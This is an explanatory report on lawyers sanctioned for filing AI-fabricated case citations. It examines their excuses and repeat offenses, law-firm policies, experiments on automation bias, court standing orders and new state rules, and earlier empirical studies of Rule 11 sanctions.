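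### What lawyers say went wrong

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on records of dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised to the court. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

Some lawyers pleaded ignorance. The lawyer in *Noland*, whom a California appeal court fined $10,000, said he had not known that AI often makes up legal sources. Paul Held, a solo practitioner in South Carolina with 40 years of experience, was "shocked" to learn this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*. Heavier fines do not deter people who see no risk, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* points out that the excuse becomes less plausible as more people learn how AI works.

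Others knew about chatbots but trusted a product made for lawyers. A Louisiana lawyer told the court that she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision without realising that it included AI. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used an AI product from Lexis since the previous summer without trouble, ignored its warning to double-check, and then ran the brief through two AI writing aids. Heavier penalties might frighten such lawyers into buying a more expensive tool instead of reading the cases.

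Lawyers who file unchecked AI output have delegated the work in different ways. A Texas lawyer said that his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge, and a Hawaii lawyer had hired a freelance colleague from New York. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions* describes a lawyer who asked her daughter, who was neither a lawyer nor a paralegal, to draft a brief. Of the 24 cases the brief cited, 17 did not exist, did not support the argument or did not contain the quoted words. In a trademark case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that a local lawyer "simply signed his name" to a paper with at least eight hallucinated citations.

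Penalties should work better against unchecked delegation than against ignorance, because people who sign a brief know whether they have opened the cases it cites. It helps if judges punish everyone who signed. ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* reports that a judge fined one lawyer $5,000 for using ChatGPT without checking its output. She also fined three colleagues between $1,000 and $3,000 each for not checking the filings, although none of them had used AI.

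Time pressure is the most familiar excuse. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline. Lawyers in Michigan said that their internet connection failed while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline, and that they checked their work less carefully than usual. Heavier penalties could deter many of these lawyers, since they usually have alternatives, such as asking for more time or citing fewer cases.

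The economic theory of deterrence best fits knowing neglect, but hardly anybody admits to it. It is easiest to recognise when lawyers keep filing false citations after a warning. For these lawyers, the size of the fine may matter less than who hears about it. The Hawaii lawyer had to pay only $100, but a local news article publicised the sanction and an opposing lawyer brought it up in court. The Hawaii lawyer told 404 Media that judges had sanctioned others whose cases were public but almost impossible to find. If that is typical, many sanctions deter only the lawyers who receive them.

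All these explanations come from people trying to avoid punishment. Courts treat bad faith more severely than carelessness, so a lawyer who knowingly took a risk has a strong incentive to call it an oversight. A New York lawyer blamed vertigo, then suggested that malware had altered his citations. The Texas lawyer also blamed computer problems, and his evidence was a $480 invoice that covered a faulty printer, default fonts and the desktop background.

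Confessions are not much more reliable, because they can lower the penalty. Judges noted this in many of the 23 sanctioned cases reviewed in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025). Some lawyers still conceal their AI use. *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (Mealey’s, 2026) reports that an Alabama judge barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use. The explanations therefore help show how an error can happen, but counting them would not show how many lawyers were really ignorant, rushed or reckless.

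### Lawyers who did it again

Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, is the clearest example of someone whom a sanction failed to deter. In February 2025 Kai Scott, a federal judge in Philadelphia, found that he had cited made-up cases in a business dispute and had "substituted technology for his own professional judgment" (*Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, E.D. Pa. 2025). The penalty was $2,500 and a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics, according to LawSites' *My Dear Miss Glory, the Robots Are Not People* (2025).

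Almost exactly a year later, Rajan filed a motion with at least one made-up case, in the same lawsuit and before the same judge. Scott's standing order required lawyers to disclose AI use in citations and certify that they had verified every one. Rajan told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had been pressed for time and took a "shortcut" (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026). He could not remember whether he had used Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. He had asked a second chatbot to check the first one's citations.

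Rajan then argued that the standing order did not clearly call for "human verification only". He also asked for a "modest deterrent penalty of $950" because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Scott (2026), in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, replied that those sanctions were for other conduct and that a series of violations suggested he needed more deterrence. At the hearing, Rajan had asked for whatever was fair "to stop me from this nonsense". The court imposed a $5,000 penalty, ordered further training, and threatened to refer him for discipline if it happened again.

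The first sanction may have had some effect, since Rajan did attempt a check. But even after the fine and the course, he had not learned that asking another chatbot is not verification. A first fine of $5,000 instead of $2,500 seems unlikely to have stopped someone who had paid $73,000 for other violations.

In several other cases, lawyers repeated the error before any court penalized them. Steven Feldman filed a brief with false citations in New York in June 2025. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. A few days before the hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief with more false citations, according to LexBlog. In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, the opposing lawyer spotted six invented cases in the opening brief. The total reached 23, and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that the appellant's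 lawyer cited many of them after learning of the problem. One of the lawyers the Mississippi judge barred in *Withers* had also kept filing unverified AI work after a warning, and XIRA reports that a Louisiana bankruptcy court sanctioned her for it too.

These lawyers ignored a direct and immediate threat, which is discouraging. But they may have had unusual trouble managing their work, and how a desperate lawyer acts with a response due in days is a poor guide to how lawyers act a year after paying a fine.

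Pfefferkorn's seems to be the only count of repeat filers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, all solo practitioners or members of small firms. Four appeared twice, and William Panichi, a family-court lawyer, appeared four times. Tyrone Blackburn, one of the four who appeared twice, had to pay more than $76,000 of an opponent's legal fees in a defamation case, according to ChurchLeaders' *TD Jakes Defamation Lawsuit Update*.

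The five account for 12 of the cases. If each of the other 102 involved one new lawyer, about 5% of the lawyers were repeaters, but this is not a reoffending rate. Courts criticized Panichi in four cases within 30 days, so he could have filed all the briefs before he read the first criticism. Most of the cases date from 2025, so many lawyers had only weeks or months to reoffend before Pfefferkorn downloaded the list. Those who were suspended or stopped litigating had no opportunity. The figure also leaves out repeaters whose second fabrication nobody noticed. On the other hand, opponents probably read a known offender's citations more closely than anyone else's, which would inflate the figure.

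Anecdotes are even worse evidence of how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend, because they describe repeat offenders without giving the total number of lawyers sanctioned. Ten repeat offenders would be a terrible result among 20 sanctioned lawyers but a fairly good one among 500. News stories also rarely cover sanctioned lawyers who go on to file accurate briefs.

Even a very low reoffending rate would not prove that sanctions deter. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case in which a lawyer cited eight non-existent cases, the judge noted that the lawyer's other filings in the lawsuit all appeared to cite real cases. Butler Snow's review of 330 filings after *Johnson* found no further fabrications. Lawyers who make this mistake once in hundreds of filings would probably not repeat it within a year even if nobody punished them. To isolate the effect of a sanction, researchers would have to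 compare the later briefs of lawyers who paid a fine with those of similar lawyers who received only a warning.

### Firms that already had rules

Morgan & Morgan, the national injury firm behind the *Wadsworth* filing, trained its lawyers when it introduced its own AI platform in November 2024. Two months later Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer there with 15 years of experience, uploaded a draft motion to the platform and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine" (requests to keep evidence out of a trial). He filed the result without checking it. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) says Ayala mistakenly thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs.

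Two more people could have caught the error. Ayala's supervisor, Morgan, and a local lawyer, Taly Goody, had their electronic signatures on the motions, but neither had read them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) notes that the invented cases looked odd even to someone who knew nothing about AI, because they had no page references and gave only a year instead of the full date. The other side raised the possibility that AI had been used on January 29, but Ayala realised something was wrong only when the judge ordered an explanation eight days later.

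The firm then reminded all its lawyers about hallucinations and added a box they must click at the start of each AI session to acknowledge the tool's limits. It also paid the other side's costs. The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each, according to ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*. In May 2026, Calvert reports, a Massachusetts judge cited Morgan's sanction when refusing to let him appear in a case there.

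A click box reminds lawyers to check AI output without confirming that they did. The written policy at Gordon Rees, another large American firm, had much the same weakness. The firm told an Alabama bankruptcy court that since June 2023 it had forbidden its lawyers to release AI material without verifying it (Gordon Rees, 2025). In July 2025 one of them, Cassie Preston, filed a motion with fabricated quotations and citations. When opponents objected, she called their suspicion of AI "unsupported". At the hearing the judge encouraged her to speak to the firm's leadership during a recess, but she did not. Management learned of the problem only after the judge's written order, a week after the opponents had raised it.

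The firm paid its opponents $55,721.20 in fees, checked Preston's earlier filings and found one other problem, in a Georgia court. It also introduced a rule that someone must check every brief in full before filing, including whether the cited cases say what the brief claims. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge publicly reprimanded Preston. He did not sanction the firm because it "took reasonable steps", as quoted in ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won’t be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

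It is unclear whether the new rule works. In December 2025 a California magistrate judge warned Gordon Rees lawyers about hallucinated citations in a brief from a different case, although the firm may have filed that brief before it changed its policy. Then an opponent in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* accused the firm of misstating cases and inventing quotations, and said the same partner was responsible for both filings. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) stresses that these are allegations, and that lawyers misdescribed cases long before ChatGPT.

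Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had stricter controls. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Yet in April 2026 the firm apologised for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion to a New York bankruptcy court. The firm's list of errors ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

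Sullivan & Cromwell said in a letter that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors, Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them. Boies Schiller had apologised earlier that year for failing to catch a co-counsel's hallucinated material. Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion, re-checked its other filings in the matter and said it was considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

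Firm policies may still help despite these failures. Firms whose rules work never appear in the database, and the low share of larger firms in Pfefferkorn's cases is what one would expect if rules helped. But the failures suggest that training and written warnings are weak controls when the person who wants to save time also decides whether to check.

Judges could give firms a stronger reason to confirm that the checks happen. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois order at the end of 2025 that made one lawyer pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented the law 14 times. The decision to spare Gordon Rees, like the earlier one on Butler Snow, may weaken firms' reason to confirm the checks.

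### Experiments on checking machine output

Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The half who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while the half who received some advice with errors planted by the researchers scored about 73%.

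Older experiments tested whether people check more when they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots in a flight simulator. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automated systems against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may lead pilots to check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found a clearer effect in a later laboratory experiment. People made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

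The two accountability experiments long predate chatbots, and neither threatened anyone's licence or income. They make it plausible that sanctions can increase checking, but probably only among lawyers who feel responsible for each citation when they sign. Requiring everyone who signs to personally open the cited cases might create that feeling better than a larger fine for someone else's mistake. None of the three experiments compared a tight deadline with a loose one, so they cannot show whether lawyers would still feel responsible when short of time.

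## Comparisons of standing orders, court rules and bar guidance

Lawyers vouch for a filing under Rule 11 when they sign it, but they can sign without thinking about the citations. Since 2023 many American judges have tried to change that with standing orders on AI, and several states have begun to rewrite their court rules. Unlike a fine, these measures reach lawyers before they have done anything wrong. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing courts with and without these measures, or the same courts before and after adopting them, so the debate about whether they work rests mostly on argument.

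### Warnings, disclosure, certification and bans

A warning about AI does not add to a lawyer's existing duties. The Arkansas Supreme Court, for example, has warned that entering confidential information into generative AI tools may breach those duties, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Warnings about invented cases also add no duty, though they can help a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots make up cases. A lawyer who knows the risk and takes it anyway learns nothing new.

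Disclosure rules require lawyers to tell the court that they used AI. In June 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, began requiring parties to name any generative AI tool they had used for research or drafting and to explain how they had used it. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) reproduce the order and several others from that summer in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Disclosure shows the judge and the opponent which briefs to check most carefully, so it should raise the probability that unverified output is detected. But this works only if lawyers are honest about using AI, and those who did not verify the output have the most to lose by disclosing it.

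Certification rules require lawyers to state that someone has checked, or will check, AI-generated text. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first such order on May 30, 2023, three days after The New York Times reported on *Mata*. Everyone who appeared before him, including pro se litigants, had to file a certificate stating either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who did not file a certificate.

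Starr required lawyers to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, so they were making a promise about briefs they might not write for months. A week after Starr's order, Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia tied the duty to each filing, which meant lawyers certified their work while they could still check the cases they cited. Anyone who used AI of any kind in a document had to disclose it there and certify that someone had verified every citation.

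A specific certificate also changes what a court can prove. Lawyers who merely sign a brief can say they made an honest mistake, but if they certify that they personally checked every citation and they didn't, they have made a false statement about their own conduct. This could matter a great deal under the Second Circuit's bad-faith test. The lawyer in *Cohen*, who was not sanctioned under that test, could not honestly have certified that he had read the three fake cases.

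Bans aim to keep AI out of filings. Judge Sharon Coleman, also in Chicago, prohibits lawyers from using AI to "draft memoranda". Ryan Walter objects in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) that it is unclear what counts as drafting. A lawyer could research with AI, write the memorandum without it and still include fake cases. Bans are also hard to enforce because AI detectors are unreliable. A lawyer who has broken a ban has an extra reason to lie when a citation turns out to be false.

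Some orders have other aims. When Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required lawyers to identify AI-drafted passages in June 2023, he said he was concerned that the programs might expose confidential business information. His order may do little about fabricated citations. A study that pooled all AI orders could therefore miss the effect of those that require checking.

### What bar guidance requires

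The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the closest thing to national guidance. It interprets the association's model conduct rules, which almost every state follows in some form, but the opinion is not binding.

Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, but not technical expertise. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The standard is stricter for court papers. Lawyers must review the output, including citations and legal analysis, and correct errors before filing. Managers must set clear policies on AI and train people to follow them.

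Under the opinion, a lawyer also generally needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved them. This gives them a slight incentive to check the draft, because checking is one of the few parts of AI-assisted drafting they can still bill for.

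Other bar bodies have gone into more detail. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, runs to 96 pages and includes a separate guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. A committee of the New York City Bar Association wants the model rules to include a national framework for AI, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

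Guidance like this probably helps most when lawyers are willing to comply but don't know how. Its effect is very hard to measure because Opinion 512 became available to lawyers in every state on the same day, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

### From individual orders to statewide rules

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had drafted without AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. According to UNC Law Library, many lawyers commented that this was unnecessary because they were already responsible for what they filed. The court dropped the idea in June 2024. It has since fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* for fabricated quotations, so it evidently did not need the rule to punish lawyers. It is unclear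 whether a certificate would have made that lawyer check the quotations.

Florida replaced a set of local orders with one statewide rule. By early 2026, several of its judicial circuits, which run the state's main trial courts, required people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. In May, the Supreme Court of Florida amended the state's rule on signatures (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can penalize a breach with anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

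The justices called the circuits' orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they created. They barred lower courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements, though judges may still warn people about AI and sanctions. In Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit, *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded the circuit's own AI order within days. The Illinois Supreme Court only advised judges not to require disclosure. Its advice is not binding, and Walter notes that several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway.

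California is changing both its statutes and its conduct rules. Senate Bill 574 passed both houses with no votes against it. It became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers will have to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and may not file papers with citations that nobody has personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the citation requirement covers every citation, including those from a paralegal or an old brief.

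Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes a late change to the bill that replaced "the attorney" responsible for a filing with "an attorney". Presumably one responsible lawyer can now do the checking for a team. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the statute also requires disclosure. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* listed a disclosure duty shortly before the governor signed the bill, but the Holland & Knight summary that Carolino reports does not mention one.

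California's conduct rules are moving more slowly. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider writing its AI guidance into them. The first draft drew attention for its breadth, as the title of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) suggests. After public comments, the bar's ethics committee settled on a narrower version in June 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to use professional judgment about AI output in general and, before citing an authority to a court, to make sure it is not fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Another round of consultation runs until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page.

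In Texas, Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock said the state's Supreme Court would discuss a complete ban on AI in legal proceedings. The court chose a verification duty instead. Its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers represent that they had verified the filing's accuracy, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". Judges would have to keep penalties proportionate. Before resorting to contempt or dismissal, they would have to try lesser sanctions or explain why those would not be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, but its *Rules Advisories* listed no final order in early September, and Demir still described the change as a proposal in October.

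| Measure | What the signer has to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit certificate | Certify that no AI was used, or that a human reviewed its text | Abandoned in June 2024 |
| Florida rule 2.515 | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| California SB 574 | File only citations that a responsible lawyer has personally verified | Signed, in force from January 1, 2027 |
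| California conduct rules | Verify that authorities exist and are not misstated or out of context | Open for comment until January 12, 2027 |
| Texas Rule 13 | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026, final approval unconfirmed |

Under Rule 11, lawyers certify only what they believe after a reasonable inquiry. The citation clauses in Florida and Texas have no such qualification, so a Florida lawyer who cites an invented case breaches the rule however reasonable the inquiry seemed. Lawyers therefore no longer have to guess how much checking a judge would consider reasonable, though judges still have discretion over whether to punish.

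The new rules are less clear about real cases that do not support the argument than about invented ones. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the page number and quotation are correct, or also that the filing correctly describes what the court decided. The Texas proposal covers fabricated holdings but excludes disputes about how to interpret existing authorities. If AI errors keep shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones, the clearest provisions will cover a smaller share of the errors.

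### Are the orders redundant?

Grossman, Grimm and Brown think judges' individual orders do more harm than good. Grimm is a retired federal judge, and the other two work in computer science at the University of Waterloo. They argue that a lawyer who files invented cases already violates Rule 11 and the conduct rules on competence and candour, and that a similar federal rule covers papers exchanged before trial. The penalties under those rules are at least as severe as any a standing order could add, so it is hard to see how another order would deter a lawyer who is not deterred by the existing rules.

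Grossman, Grimm and Brown also see drawbacks in individual judges' orders. A lawyer who polishes a brief with Grammarly, or searches a legal database that has AI features, may not know whether to report it. Explaining how one used AI can reveal legal strategy. Lawyers also have to find out what each judge requires and risk a sanction if they miss something. The three fear that lawyers and self-represented litigants will avoid tools that could save them time and money. They would prefer general warnings, or court-wide rules adopted after public comment, and they do not object to requiring self-represented litigants to disclose help from AI. Florida's rule comes close to this, except that the justices invited comments only after adopting it.

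The argument that standing orders are redundant is strongest for lawyers who weigh penalties, since an order that repeats Rule 11 leaves the penalty roughly the same. It is weaker for lawyers who are ignorant or too trusting, because an order can inform them or make them open the cited cases without raising the fine. The argument also leaves out the value of a false certificate as evidence.

The fear that the orders would scare people away from AI now seems somewhat exaggerated, because AI drafting has spread quickly despite them. It may have spread more slowly among lawyers appearing before the judges who issued the orders, but nobody seems to have checked. Grossman, Grimm and Brown were right that developers would soon build generative AI into ordinary software, which weakens the case for disclosure in particular. If nearly every brief involves some AI and lawyers disclose it honestly,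 the disclosures don't help a judge decide which briefs to check.

Raymond Brescia, a professor at Albany Law School, sees rules issued in advance as a complement to sanctions. This is plausible, because lawyers hear about other lawyers' fines only by chance, while those who read a judge's requirements before appearing will see an order. A lawyer who has read a clear instruction will also struggle to plead ignorance later. But the instruction has to be very clear, or a lawyer may argue, as Raja Rajan did, that it did not plainly require a human to check.

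Walter is more pessimistic about disclosure and concludes that requirements of all kinds are failing. He thinks a certificate adds nothing practical to Rule 11, and that a court can discover a false one only after the lawyer has filed it. He would prefer a check at the moment of filing. His main evidence is a count of over 1,500 American cases in three years, more than 650 of them from 2026. That total appears to be wrong for the United States. UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in the Charlotin database at the start of June, four days before Walter's article appeared, and his figure is much closer to the worldwide total.

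Even a correct national total would not support Walter's conclusion, because it mixes courts that require disclosure with courts that don't. He mentions that the federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require both disclosure and certification, and that hallucinated cases can still get into the record there. But these rules could reduce fabrications without stopping all of them, and he gives no figures on whether lawyers file fewer in those courts than they would without the rules.

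### Canada's missing declarations

Canada's Federal Court seems to have published the only count of how many people comply with a disclosure rule. Since December 2023 it has required a declaration in any document that is prepared for a case and contains AI-generated content. In 2024 it received only a handful of declarations, although people filed well over 20,000 documents or cases with it.

If AI had generated text in 1% of 20,000 filings, there should have been 200 declarations. That rate is plausible, since Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of American federal complaints in 2023 and far more later. Some of the gap may come from the rule's scope. The declaration covers AI-generated content, so a lawyer who only asked a chatbot to criticise a draft did not have to make one. Other lawyers may not have known about the requirement, or may have feared that a declaration would make the judge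 distrust the whole document.

Whatever the mix, so few declarations can hardly have helped the judges decide which filings to examine. The low count suggests that a short notice does not change lawyers' habits by itself, even when complying takes only one sentence. It does not show that Canadian lawyers left their citations unchecked, because a lawyer can verify everything and still forget the declaration.

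Compliance with certification rules is harder to measure. A missing certificate is easy to spot, but someone has to check the citations to detect a false one.

### England after *Ayinde*

In England, a senior court replaced gentle guidance with an explicit threat, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. On June 6, 2025, the High Court ruled on two matters together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

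English regulators and professional bodies had already published guidance on AI. The judges said that guidance alone was not enough, and listed what lawyers could face: public criticism, costs orders, referral to their regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask about those steps in future cases. The judges referred the lawyers in both matters to their regulators.

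Lee, a barrister who runs the best-known British tracker, knew of only two or three cases in February 2025 and had recorded 100 by late October 2026. He had expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by then. His figures cannot show whether *Ayinde* made lawyers more careful.

The tracker provides almost no baseline from before *Ayinde*, because Lee knew of so few cases when he began writing about them, less than four months before the judgment. *Ayinde* gave judges and opponents a strong reason to look for fabricated citations and report them, so the count could have risen even if lawyers were checking more. The tracker covers the whole United Kingdom, but *Ayinde* binds only courts in England and Wales. Lee also includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns against using his percentages to compare error rates between groups.

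Most of the entries have little to do with the threat to lawyers. Lee provisionally classifies 64% of them under litigants in person (the British term for pro se litigants), a category that also includes lawyers representing themselves. Only 18% involve lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Carolino reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, has urged judges to use costs orders against litigants in person who file AI "slop". Such orders are a more relevant threat than referral to a regulator for people with no licence.

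Lawyers' 18% share is less than half their share in the American entries. The kind of court involved is a simpler explanation for this gap than greater care among English lawyers. Employment tribunals and the two general tiers of tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 61% of Lee's entries.

Even a perfect list would contain too few lawyers for a before-and-after test. If all 18 entries fell within two equal periods before and after the judgment, and lawyers' behaviour did not change, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 6 would still arise by chance about one time in four.

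### A study that would answer the question

The random sample of briefs that would give better counts could also show whether orders work. Researchers would take courts that adopted a certification order at different times, sample lawyers' briefs by filing date, and check the citations in each. If $A$ is the share of briefs with a fabricated authority in courts that adopted an order, and $B$ the share in courts that had not yet done so, the estimated effect is

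$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

In a hypothetical example, the share falls from 2.0% to 1.5% in courts with the order and rises from 1.0% to 1.5% in the others. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the order lowered the share by one percentage point. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would suggest no effect, because both shares are then 1.5%.

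That condition could easily fail, because a court may adopt an order just after an unusually bad run of fabrications, and the rate would then probably fall back even without the order. Several years of data from before the order would help to show whether the courts' fabrication rates had been moving in parallel. The comparison group should also exclude courts that already have an order, because that order's effect may still be growing.

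A fixed sample avoids a problem with the Charlotin database, which is that a judge who has just issued an order may look harder for fabrications, making them appear more common in that judge's court. Leaving out pro se litigants keeps the rapid growth in their filings from distorting the result. Researchers should also estimate how many briefs lawyers drafted with AI, so they can tell whether an order made lawyers check more or discouraged them from using AI, which is the harm that Grossman, Grimm and Brown feared.

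If 1% of briefs contained a fabrication and an order halved that rate, the study would need more than 43,000 briefs, about 11,000 for each of the four shares, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Software would have to do the initial search for non-existent cases, and people would check what it flagged. Identifying real cases that do not support the argument would take far more work, so researchers might have to study those in a smaller sample, with less precision.

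Individual judges' orders make it easier to study whether such orders work, because many federal courts assign new cases to judges more or less at random. Lawyers with similar cases in the same courthouse therefore face different orders by chance. Strict judges may be more likely to issue orders, but researchers could account for some of this by looking at the same judges' earlier cases. Lawyers who start checking AI output for one judge may also do so for the others, which would make an order look less effective than it is.

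Researchers could also compare Florida's circuits. Before June 15, 2026, some required disclosure and certification and others did not, but the same rule has applied in all of them since. If the local orders reduced fabrications, circuits without one should have had a higher rate of them before that date, other things being equal, and the gap should have narrowed afterwards. Researchers could still collect the older briefs to test this.

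## Studies of Rule 11 before AI

Nobody has yet compared courts with and without AI orders, but researchers have studied what happened when Rule 11's sanctions changed. In 1983 federal rulemakers made sanctions mandatory and extended them to lawyers who were merely careless. In 1993 they gave judges back their discretion and let lawyers withdraw a bad filing without a penalty. Each change was a kind of natural experiment because it took effect on a known date. But it applied to every lawyer in federal court, so no federal court stayed under the old rule to serve as a comparison.

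### Why the rule changed twice

Under the original 1938 rule, a lawyer's signature certified that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, the pleading had good ground. Lawyers risked discipline only for a wilful violation, so a lawyer who believed an invented case was real would probably not have been disciplined.

Kritzer and Zemans report in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* that between 1938 and 1976, judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in only three of the 19 reported cases in which someone had requested them. The committee that drafts the federal rules concluded that Rule 11 had not deterred abuse. The 1983 version of the rule required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, so what they should have known now mattered as well as what they knew. If a filing broke the rule, the judge had to impose a sanction, which could include the opponent's legal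 fees.

*An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (1985), published by the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, says the changes to the rule were meant to make courts apply stricter standards and impose sanctions more willingly. The changes could therefore deter lawyers only if judges first changed how they applied the rule. Kritzer and Zemans write that nobody had checked whether there were many frivolous cases to deter.

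By 1990 the rule had become so controversial that the committee held hearings and asked the Federal Judicial Center for a study. The Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) explains that the committee found the criticisms often exaggerated but with some merit. The rule affected plaintiffs more than defendants and sometimes caused trouble for people with novel legal arguments. Judges used it mostly to make one side pay the other's fees. It also gave lawyers little reason to abandon a position once they realised it was wrong, because backing down did not undo the violation and could look like a confession.

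The 1993 version addressed each of these complaints. It allowed judges to leave a violation unpunished and limited any sanction to what deterrence required, so fee awards became less common. It also introduced the safe harbor, a 21-day grace period after an opponent's motion.

### Reported sanctions and real misconduct

Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 379 reported cases between 1983 and 1989, or roughly 60 a year, compared with one every 13 years before 1977.

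The number could have risen sharply even if no lawyer behaved worse. In August 1983, the rule began to prohibit careless filings that had been lawful, judges could no longer overlook violations they found, and opponents had a reason to complain because they could hope to recover their fees. Because these changes took effect together, the count alone cannot show how much each contributed, or whether lawyers' behaviour also changed.

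Published opinions were also a poor record of what courts did. The Federal Judicial Center searched the dockets of 55,328 civil cases in five federal districts, most of them filed between 1987 and 1990. It found 980 cases in which someone had raised Rule 11, and 769 rulings. Only 66 published opinions on the rule came from those districts between 1983 and 1989. Nationally, ten districts produced 58% of the published opinions and two produced 38%. Differences between districts in the number of published opinions would therefore mostly have reflected judges' publishing habits rather than rates of misconduct.

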